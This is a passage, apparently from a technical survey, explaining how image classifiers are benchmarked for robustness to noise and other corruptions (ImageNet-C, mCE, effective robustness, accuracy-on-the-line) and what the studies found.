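Gaussian noise, the bell-curve noise of a camera sensor, is most visible in poor light because the camera then has to amplify a weak signal and amplifies the sensor's small errors with it. Write *x* for one of a pixel's three colour values, scaled so that 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. The program adds a random number *z* with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$:

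$$x' = \operatorname{clip}(x + z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Clipping sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

Shot noise would be there even with a perfect sensor, because light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel receives *N* photons on average, the actual number varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 photons that is a variation of 1 percent, and with 100 photons it is 10 percent. The program draws a photon count *n* from the Poisson distribution, which describes such counts, and converts it back to a brightness:

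$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{n}{\lambda}\right), \qquad n \sim \operatorname{Poisson}(\lambda x).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average number of photons at full brightness, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more noise. Bright areas vary more than dark ones, and a completely black value stays black.

Impulse noise can come from errors in transmitting or converting the data. It leaves most values alone and destroys the rest:

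$$x' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2,\\ x & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2.\end{cases}$$

Impulse noise in a grey image looks like salt and pepper, with white and black dots scattered across it. ImageNet-C applies the noise to red, green and blue separately, which produces brightly coloured dots.

The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code with these settings:

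| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise, $\lambda$ | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise, *p* | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The Gaussian settings run from about 20 to 97 on the 256-step scale, nearly the range that Dodge and Karam used. Google's service failed at an average of 14.25 percent impulse noise, which is between severities 3 and 4.

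At severity 5, Gaussian noise pushes nearly a fifth of the values in a medium grey area, where all three colour values of each pixel are 0.5, to 0 or 1. Under shot noise, each of these values receives 1.5 photons on average, so 22 percent receive none and become 0, 19 percent receive three or more and become 1, and the rest become 1/3 or 2/3. Impulse noise replaces 27 percent of the values, but because each pixel has three, it changes $1 - 0.73^3$, or 61 percent, of the pixels.

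### How the error rates become one score

A tester first measures the classifier's top-1 error $E_{s,c}$ for each corruption *c* at each severity *s*. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors on the same images. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

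and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c.$$

AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A classifier can score above 100 if it makes more errors than AlexNet.

A classifier with a very low clean error could have a good mCE and still get much worse when noise is added. The relative corruption error therefore compares only the rise above the clean error:

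$$\text{relative CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise. AlexNet's average error there is 88.6 percent, so ResNet-50's is 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9 percent. The rest follows by subtracting the clean errors:

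| | Clean error | Average error with Gaussian noise | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 88.6% | 45.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 70.9% | 47.0 points |
| ResNet-50 as a percentage of AlexNet | 55 | 80 | 104 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise raises its error rate slightly more, by 47.0 percentage points compared with 45.1 for AlexNet. The ratio of these increases is about 104%, which agrees with the relative corruption error that Hendrycks and Dietterich published.

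*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) defines robustness as the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. By this definition, ResNet-50 is almost twice as robust as AlexNet. Its accuracy fell from 76.1 to 29.1 percent, so it kept 38 percent of its clean accuracy, while AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 11.4 percent and kept about 20 percent. ResNet-50's relative corruption error of 104 suggests instead that it is a little less robust than AlexNet, but that measure does not account for AlexNet having less accuracy to lose.

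Neither the relative corruption error nor the ordinary corruption error is much use alone. For example, a program that guesses at random has an error of 99.9 percent with or without noise. Its relative corruption error is therefore 0, the same as a perfectly robust classifier's, but its ordinary corruption error for Gaussian noise is 113.

Label errors also affect the two scores differently. ImageNet-C uses the validation set's labels, so each wrong label is repeated in all 75 versions of its image. The ordinary corruption error includes the resulting mistakes. Subtracting the clean error removes many of them, because a classifier that correctly names the object in a mislabeled image is marked wrong both with and without the corruption.

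### ImageNet-P: does the answer stay the same?

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which measures whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer as an image changes slightly. Each validation image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before, for example shifted sideways by one pixel. The benchmark uses ten kinds of change, including tilting, rotation, brightness and two kinds of noise.

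For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, with $x_j^{(i)}$ for frame *j* of sequence *i*, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's first guess changes:

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(x_j^{(i)}\big) \neq f\big(x_{j-1}^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

In the noise sequences the frames do not follow from each other, so the comparison is always with the clean first frame.

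When the size of the picture changed gradually, ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, had a flip probability of 15.6 percent. That means its answer changed between four and five times, on average, over 30 steps. Flip probability doesn't depend on the correct label, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would get a perfect score of 0. ImageNet-P is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

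### Does it matter that the unit is AlexNet?

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the corruptions unequal weights. One percentage point of error adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness, where AlexNet does fairly well, but only 1.1 for impulse noise. The same reduction in error therefore lowers mCE more on corruptions that AlexNet handles well.

Hendrycks and Dietterich reply that any baseline works, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE the average error. The choice of baseline makes very little difference for ResNet-50. Multiplying its published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives an average error of about 61 percent, compared with 79 percent for AlexNet. The ratio of the two is 77 percent, close to the published mCE of 76.7 percent. The baseline's weighting of the corruptions could still change the order of two classifiers with nearly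 equal scores.

People can easily misread an mCE of 76.7 as an error rate of 76.7 percent. Fischer and Alemi report the plain average error next to the mCE, which avoids that confusion.

### The same network, two scores

Lopes and colleagues used a baseline ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6, rather than the usual 76.7, according to the ImageNet-C project's README (ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy). Their training method lowered the mCE to 74.3, which is 6.3 points better than their own baseline but only 2.4 points better than the usual one.

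Fischer and Alemi note that researchers have used slightly different pipelines to load, resize and corrupt the images for ImageNet-C. They took their data preparation and AlexNet error rates from another group. The order of the steps, for example, can matter a good deal. If a program adds independent noise to each pixel of a photograph and then halves the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, the noise's standard deviation is also halved, so severity 3 ends up close to severity 1. A program that shrinks the photograph first keeps the full amount of noise. The published figures do not show how much of the gap between 76.7 and 80.6 came from the pipeline and how much from the training of the two networks.

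Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to download the ImageNet-C images instead of computing the corruptions themselves, so that everyone tests on identical pictures. But they saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image with Gaussian noise has some JPEG compression too. Compression this light probably does little harm by itself, since Dodge and Karam found hardly any loss of accuracy until the JPEG quality was very low. It may still alter the noise, because JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and noise consists largely of fine detail. An ImageNet-C score for Gaussian noise therefore measures accuracy under noise followed by compression, so it isn't strictly comparable to a score computed by adding noise in memory without compressing the image afterwards.

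### Overlapping corruptions

Three of the 15 corruptions are noises and four are blurs, but none hides part of the object, shifts the picture or rotates it. Laugros and colleagues objected in 2019 that this gives some kinds of damage too much weight and others none. To support this, they trained copies of ResNet-18 on a five-class subset of ImageNet, adding a different noise to the training images of each. These are the shares of clean accuracy that the networks kept:

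| Trained with | Tested with Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Speckle noise | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Training on any one of the noises protects the network against all three. If this also holds for the stronger noise in ImageNet-C, the rule against training on the test corruptions has a loophole. The 2018 version explicitly allowed researchers to train on the four extra corruptions, which include speckle noise. Training a network on speckle noise would comply with the rule and still prepare it well for a fifth of the test.

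Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned the idea into a number. Let $R_{c}^{m}$ be the share of clean accuracy that network *m* keeps under corruption *c*. One network trains without corruptions (0), one with corruption 1 and one with corruption 2. The overlap is

$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{1} - R_2^{0}}{R_2^{2} - R_2^{0}} + \frac{R_1^{2} - R_1^{0}}{R_1^{1} - R_1^{0}}\right)\right\}.$$

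Each fraction divides the protection gained by training on the other corruption by the protection gained by training on the corruption being tested. For Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, the table gives (0.98 − 0.79)/(0.99 − 0.79) = 0.95 and (0.99 − 0.81)/(0.98 − 0.81) = 1.06, so the overlap is about 1.0. The same calculation with the 2019 results for defocus and motion blur gives 0.8. Two unrelated corruptions would have an overlap of 0.

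Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap between every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C and found significant overlap among the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. They then compared four versions of ResNet-50 trained to be more robust with an ordinary ResNet-50. The robust versions' average corruption error was 10 to 22 points lower on the three noises, four blurs and pixelation, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven corruptions. The developers of these versions had used ImageNet-C to judge their methods, so it is not surprising that the methods worked best on the kinds of damage that dominate it.

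Laugros and colleagues also found two simple corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C. One paints the edges of the picture a single shade, and the other covers a random square. Three of the four robust networks did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both. The DeepAugment network, for example, had corruption errors of 60 and 72, compared with 53 and 63 for the ResNet-50. A good mCE therefore does not guarantee robustness to corruptions that ImageNet-C leaves out.

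The README recommends checking each method's results on all 15 corruptions, because some methods are exceptional against noise, while others improve results on some corruptions and worsen them on others. Reading the full table solves the problem of weighting, but not the problem of corruptions missing from the benchmark.

A later test set, ImageNet-C-bar, uses corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) lists ten, including a checkerboard pattern, concentric waves, sparkles and the rippling light seen at the bottom of a swimming pool. Several are other kinds of noise. In brown noise, for instance, neighbouring pixels change together, which produces blotches instead of fine grain. A method that has only learned to ignore fine grain should do badly on it. However, a test set with more types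 of noise is more likely to include some that overlap.

Some classifiers are trained on billions of images from the web, many of which are already noisy, blurred or compressed, so the corruptions in ImageNet-C may not be new to them. LAION-C, a test set from 2025, therefore uses much stranger distortions.

### Artificial damage and real damage

ImageNet-C's noise formulas simplify what happens in a real camera, where noise enters at the sensor before the camera reconstructs the colours, adjusts the brightness and usually compresses the file. These steps spread the errors over neighbouring pixels, whereas ImageNet-C adds noise to finished photographs, independently at every pixel. The shot-noise formula also treats the stored pixel value as an amount of light, although image files store brightness on a curve that gives more steps to dark tones.

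The weather effects are even cruder. Frost is a photograph of frost blended into the image. In the code that yamle copies, fog is a random cloudy pattern added to the whole picture, so an object in the foreground can disappear while the hills behind it stay clear. ImageNet-3DCC, a test set from 2022, instead estimates how far away each part of the scene is and makes the fog thicker with distance.

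Artificial damage lets the tester control how strong the damage is while keeping everything else in the photograph the same. Real photographs taken in fog also differ in their objects, places and cameras, so it is hard to tell what caused a lower score. The two kinds of test measure different things, and the README refers readers to ImageNet-A, which consists of unmodified photographs, and ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 artistic versions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos.

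### Five steps or a continuous scale?

ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five fixed severity levels, but the same level can have opposite effects on different pictures. The same increase in brightness may make the object in a dark photograph easier to see and wash out a bright photograph.

In their 2019 test, Laugros and colleagues used a range of strengths for each corruption instead of fixed settings. They set the lower limit where an ordinary network began to lose accuracy, and the upper limit where the picture became unpleasant for people to look at. ImageNet-CCC keeps fixed settings but uses 20 per parameter. It tests methods that let a network adapt while the conditions change.

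Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measure how much each individual picture has suffered. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of a picture's visual information has survived. For an original image *x* and its corrupted version *x′*, the loss is

$$v = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x')\big),$$

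which is 0 for an undamaged picture and 1 when nothing is left. They draw the strength of the corruption at random for each image, compute *v*, and group together the images with the same loss. The accuracy in each group gives a point on a graph of accuracy against *v*. A smooth curve $s(v)$ through the points fills the gaps, and the final score is the area under it:

$$R = \int_0^1 s(v)\,dv.$$

Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80 percent at *v* = 0 to 60 percent at *v* = 0.5, and then in a steeper line to 0 at *v* = 1. The first half contributes 0.5 × 70 = 35 and the second 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the score is 50 percent. If another classifier has the same accuracy up to *v* = 0.5 but then falls in a straight line to 0 at *v* = 0.6, its score is 35 + 0.1 × 30 = 38 percent. A test with few images beyond *v* = 0.5 would hardly distinguish the two.

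Shen and colleagues measured how much of the scale ImageNet-C covers by dividing it into 40 equal parts and counting a part as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption as their own test, but its coverage was low because those images all come from the same five settings.

The continuous score gives every level of damage equal weight, which is also an arbitrary choice. Half of the score comes from images that have lost more than half of their visual information, and such images may be rare in practice. Shen and colleagues allow for other weightings, such as one that favours heavy snow for a classifier used in the Arctic. VIF works only for changes to pixel values, so their 14 corruptions exclude rotations and other changes of shape.

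## Does higher accuracy on clean images bring robustness to noise?

Classifiers with higher accuracy on clean images usually make fewer mistakes on noisy ones too. But noise raised ResNet-50's error by slightly more percentage points than it did AlexNet's. The increase in error from noise shrank only with newer designs, larger networks and far more training images.

### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

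Hendrycks and Dietterich tested well-known networks, trained only on clean ImageNet images, on ImageNet-C. The clean error, mCE and relative mCE below are their figures. The last two columns average the results for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, converted back to ordinary top-1 error rates.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Error with noise (%) | Rise caused by noise (points) |
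|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.1 | 46.6 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 95.5 | 53.7 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 79.9 | 49.7 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 76.0 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 73.6 | 49.7 |

SqueezeNet is a small network whose designers wanted AlexNet's accuracy with one-fiftieth of the weights.

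ResNet-50 has the best mCE in the table, which means it makes the fewest mistakes on damaged photographs. It named about one noisy picture in four correctly, while AlexNet named only about one in ten. By relative mCE, which counts only the error that damage adds, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet. Between the two networks, error fell by 19.6 points on clean pictures and by 16.5 points on noisy ones. Most of the progress on clean pictures carried over to noisy ones, but the gap between the two error rates grew by about 3 points.

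Hendrycks and Dietterich cared most about that gap. They concluded that mCE had fallen mostly because classifiers had become more accurate in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed since AlexNet. They wrote, "Thus our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman," but they did not test people on ImageNet-C, so the comparison with humans rests on earlier experiments by other groups.

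The score of 105.0 is also an average of very different results. A change in brightness raised AlexNet's error by 13.0 points and ResNet-50's by 8.3, whereas JPEG compression raised AlexNet's by 17.2 points and ResNet-50's by 22.8. The relative corruption errors for the three types of noise are close to the average, at 104 to 107.

### What a rise in error leaves out

If two networks have the same error rate on clean images, the one whose error rate rises less under noise is more robust, but this comparison can mislead when their clean error rates differ.

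Suppose network A names 60 of 100 photographs correctly, and network B names the same 60 plus 20 harder ones. Noise makes both networks fail on the same 30 of the 60, and B also fails on all 20 of the harder ones. Both networks now name the same 30 noisy photographs correctly, but A's error has risen by 30 points and B's by 50. B looks much less robust only because it had more correct answers to lose. Something like this may have happened between AlexNet and ResNet-50, because the pictures that only the better network can name are probably the ones that noise spoils most easily. Testing this would require comparing the networks' answers picture by picture, since average error rates don't show which pictures each network names correctly.

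AlexNet also had less room to get worse. Its error could rise by only about 56 points before reaching the level of random guessing, and noise raised it by 83 percent of that amount. ResNet-50's error could rise by 76 points, and noise raised it by 65 percent of that amount.

Statisticians often handle such limits by stretching the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The probit scale replaces an accuracy *p* with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1, and 97.7 percent becomes 2, so going from 84.1 to 97.7 counts as much as going from 50 to 84.1. On this scale, Gaussian noise lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 0.16 to −1.21 (a loss of 1.37) and ResNet-50's from 0.71 to −0.55 (a loss of 1.26). This makes ResNet-50 slightly more robust than AlexNet, although it was slightly less robust in percentage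 points. The conclusion that robustness had barely changed holds in both percentage points and probit units, but not for the share of clean accuracy that the networks kept under Gaussian noise, which rose from about 20 to 38 percent.

### Networks that did better than their clean error suggests

The same paper has some clear exceptions. Along a straight line from AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE falls by 1.19 points for each point that clean error falls. The "expected mCE" below extends that line to newer networks.

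| Network | Clean error (%) | Expected mCE | Actual mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 75.5 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNeXt came second in the 2016 contest. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the feature maps of all the earlier layers in its block. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE, so anyone choosing between the two by clean error would pick the one that does worse on corrupted images.

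This evidence is weaker for DenseNet-121, because its lead over ResNet-50 is 3.3 points of mCE, less than the 3.9-point gap between the two published baselines for ResNet-50. The other three networks lead by 8.5 to 14.5 points, which is too much for that gap to explain.

Larger networks seem to be more robust. The larger DenseNet's clean error was 2.7 points lower than the smaller one's, and its mCE was 7.0 points lower. For ResNeXt, the differences were 1.9 and 6.0 points. In both cases mCE fell much more than the line would predict. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested CondenseNets, which remove many connections to save computing. One had a clean error of 26.3 percent and an mCE of 80.8, well above DenseNet-121's 73.4. A smaller version had a clean error of 28.9 percent and an mCE of 84.6. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that large networks have more redundancy, and so more ways to recognise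 an object when part of the evidence is damaged. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Two changes to the networks helped particularly with noise. Multigrid networks process coarse and fine versions of the picture together in every layer. They had a clean error of 24.6 percent and an mCE of 73.3. On noise they clearly beat ResNets and another multiscale design, probably because shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels and cancels much of the noise. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 lowered error by 1.8 points on clean images and by 6.6 points on noisy ones. The larger gain on noisy images is surprising, because batch normalisation uses stored averages that suit clean photographs.

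### Effective robustness

The line from AlexNet to ResNet-50 rests on two networks. Taori and colleagues made the same idea into a general measure by fitting the line to 78 ordinary networks, from AlexNet to recent designs, that had all trained on the contest's data without any special method for robustness. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of classifier *f* on the standard images and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted ones. The fitted curve $\beta(x)$ gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a network with standard accuracy *x*. Effective robustness is whatever the classifier achieves beyond that:

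$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Taori and colleagues give an example with two classifiers. The first falls from 80 percent accuracy on the standard images to 75 percent on the shifted ones, and the second falls from 90 to 76. If ordinary networks with 80 percent on the standard images usually get 65 on the shifted ones, and those with 90 percent usually get 80, then the first classifier has an effective robustness of 75 − 65 = +10 points and the second has 76 − 80 = −4. The second is less robust by this measure, but it is still the better one to use because it is more accurate on both sets of images.

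A training method can also raise $\rho$ by making a network worse on clean images, which lowers the expected value. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when someone applies the method to a network *f* and gets $f'$:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Relative robustness is unrelated to relative mCE, despite the similar name. A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive. On a test that scores a classifier by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, ResNet-50s trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. They lost less accuracy than expected, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more of the frames correctly.

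### How well does clean accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that an ImageNet score supports wider claims, such as progress in image classification generally, only if we make further assumptions and have evidence for those assumptions. Two large studies tested one such assumption, that a network with a better ImageNet score will also do better on other kinds of pictures.

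Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 settings. The models included the 78 ordinary networks, 86 built or trained for robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Clean accuracy closely predicted accuracy on unmodified photographs from new sources. $R^2$, the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in varied scenes. Nearly all the networks lost some accuracy on the new photographs, but the size of each loss was predictable.

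Taori and colleagues also asked whether models that resist corruptions unusually well do unusually well on new photographs. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, and for ObjectNet it was −0.01. It was higher for two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52, perhaps because video frames often have blur and compression of their own. A model's mCE is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle clean photographs from another source.

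Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 test runs. They included old methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures. Much of the work used CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure only 32 × 32 pixels and therefore allow researchers to train a thousand models. These are the fits on the probit scale:

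| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

For the repeat collection, training for longer, adjusting the settings, or using anywhere from 1 to 80 percent of the training images only moved a model along the line. Old methods and deep networks fell on the same line. Clean accuracy also predicted accuracy in fog very well, but it accounted for less than half of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise.

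Accuracy on familiar data sometimes predicts little about accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from another hospital. Networks with 95 percent accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 95 percent on the new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can even reverse. When the training data are flawed and contain many nuisance features, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on shifted data. The paper also proves, for a simple linear classifier, when this produces a large error.

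### Why Gaussian noise breaks the line

Miller and colleagues explain the difference with a small mathematical model. Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and treat a picture *x* as a list of *d* numbers that scatter around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ adds up the weighted numbers and answers with the sign of the total. For a picture of class *y*, the total times *y* has mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|\theta\|\sigma$, so the accuracy is

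$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}\right).$$

Now let the pictures change. The difference between the classes shrinks by a factor $\alpha$, the scatter grows by a factor $\gamma$, and the class means shift by an amount *s* in a random direction $\Delta$. Putting the new mean and scatter into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + \frac{s}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

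The fraction at the end measures how closely the classifier's weights line up with the random direction. In *d* dimensions it is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.018 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, so the last term is nearly zero. Every linear classifier therefore falls close to a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, however it was trained. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 84.1 percent accuracy on the original pictures has 75.8 percent on the shifted ones, and one with 97.7 percent has 91.9 percent.

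This argument assumes that pictures vary equally in every direction, but real pictures do not. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so photographs vary a lot in their broad areas of light and dark and very little in fine detail. Gaussian noise that is independent at every pixel adds the same amount of variation to both.

A case with two features shows what this does. For the broad feature, the class means are ±2 and the standard deviation is 2. For the fine feature, they are ±0.2 and 0.2. Classifier A uses only the broad feature and classifier B only the fine one. Both have an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1 percent. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is then added to each feature. Because variances add, the accuracies become

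$$\text{A: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{4+1}}\right) = 81.4\%, \qquad \text{B: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.04+1}}\right) = 57.8\%.$$

The two classifiers had identical clean accuracy, but with the noise added, one of them is only slightly more accurate than guessing. Clean accuracy cannot be used to distinguish them because it does not show which features a classifier uses. If the noise had instead increased each feature's variance by a quarter, both classifiers would have scored 81.4 percent.

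Miller and colleagues tested this on real pictures. They replaced the independent noise with noise that had the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 photographs, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together. The $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This result supports their explanation, although a model of two classes and linear classifiers is much simpler than a deep network, and they do not claim that it covers every exception.

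Miller and colleagues found that, for many corruptions, the relation between accuracy on clean and corrupted images is closer to a straight line on ImageNet-C than on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, but they left the reason open. The seven networks in the first table are consistent with this finding. Their clean accuracy accounts for roughly 80 percent of the variation in their accuracy under Gaussian noise, on the probit scale, though seven networks give only a rough estimate. Networks with similar clean errors can still differ a good deal under noise. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have clean errors of 31.0 and 30.2 percent, but noise raises them to 88.3 and 79.9 percent.

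### A larger network and 300 million more pictures

The largest early improvement on ImageNet-C came from Google. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) introduced Noisy Student training, in which a network first learns from the labelled ImageNet pictures. This network, the teacher, then labels 300 million unlabelled pictures. A larger network, the student, learns from both sets and becomes the teacher for the next round. The "noise" in the name means anything that makes the student's task harder during training, such as dropout, skipping random layers and altering the pictures.

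| | Clean top-1 error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 |
| Noisy Student | 11.6 | 28.3 |

Xie and colleagues compare Noisy Student with an earlier result that had an mCE of 45.7. A network's average error on ImageNet-C is roughly its mCE multiplied by AlexNet's average error of 79 percent, an approximation that holds for ResNet-50. It gives about 22 percent for Noisy Student, so damage raised its error by only about 11 points, compared with 35 for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50. The 2019 finding that robustness in itself had barely changed does not apply to Noisy Student, which had a much lower clean error than either older network and lost much less accuracy to damage.

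It is harder to say why, because the student was larger than earlier networks, had far more training images, and was trained on altered images. The final score does not show how much each difference contributed. The alterations came from RandAugment, which includes changes in brightness and contrast, so training partly covered two of the 15 corruptions.

The gain also did not extend to every kind of shift. On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues expected a network with Noisy Student's clean accuracy to lose 8.6 points. Noisy Student lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points, among the better results they found. Other networks with extra data did about as well, including a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes (2.1 points) and several ResNeXts trained on a billion Instagram pictures (1.5). But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures scored −0.23, so a large number of training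 pictures does not guarantee effective robustness.

Taori and colleagues also repeatedly halved the contest's training set, down to one thirty-second of its size, and in another test they removed classes. Accuracy fell each time, but the networks stayed on the same line. More pictures of the same kind improve accuracy without adding robustness to a new source. If extra data improves robustness, it is probably because it contains something the original set lacks.

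### Had the web-trained models seen the damage before?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures on the web and their accompanying text. It can classify pictures without further training by comparing each picture with a written description of each class. Models of this type do far better than ordinary ImageNet networks on many shifted test sets. They may have learned to recognise objects in a more general way, or their training pictures may have been more like the test pictures.

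Miller and colleagues have some evidence for the second explanation. On CIFAR-10, CLIP scored above the line for models trained only on CIFAR-10. On satellite photographs, a version of CLIP with a newly trained last layer was no more robust than the line predicts. They suggest that this is because the web has many pictures of cats and lorries but few satellite images of the kind in the test. Their mathematical model also supports the second explanation. In it, the line holds only if the classifier's weights are unrelated to the direction of the shift, and training on pictures that already contain the shift breaks that condition.

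In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make the argument for noise and blur. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures resembling each family of corruption, including noise. Their own test uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web, including mosaics of other photographs, pictures redrawn in short vertical lines, and a checkerboard of very light and very dark squares. To make the task manageable for people, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16, such as "bird" and "boat".

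Li and colleagues also measured the distance between the collections with a standard formula that compares the features a network extracts from each. The distance from LAION pictures was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. This supports the claim that ImageNet-C is closer than LAION-C to what web-trained models have seen, but it does not establish how much of the models' robustness comes from that similarity. A direct test would be to remove noisy and blurred pictures from the training data, retrain the model, and measure how much its accuracy on ImageNet-C falls.

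Here are some of their results. The clean accuracies cover all 1,000 classes and the LAION-C accuracies cover 16 classes, so subtracting one column from the other does not give the accuracy lost to the distortions.

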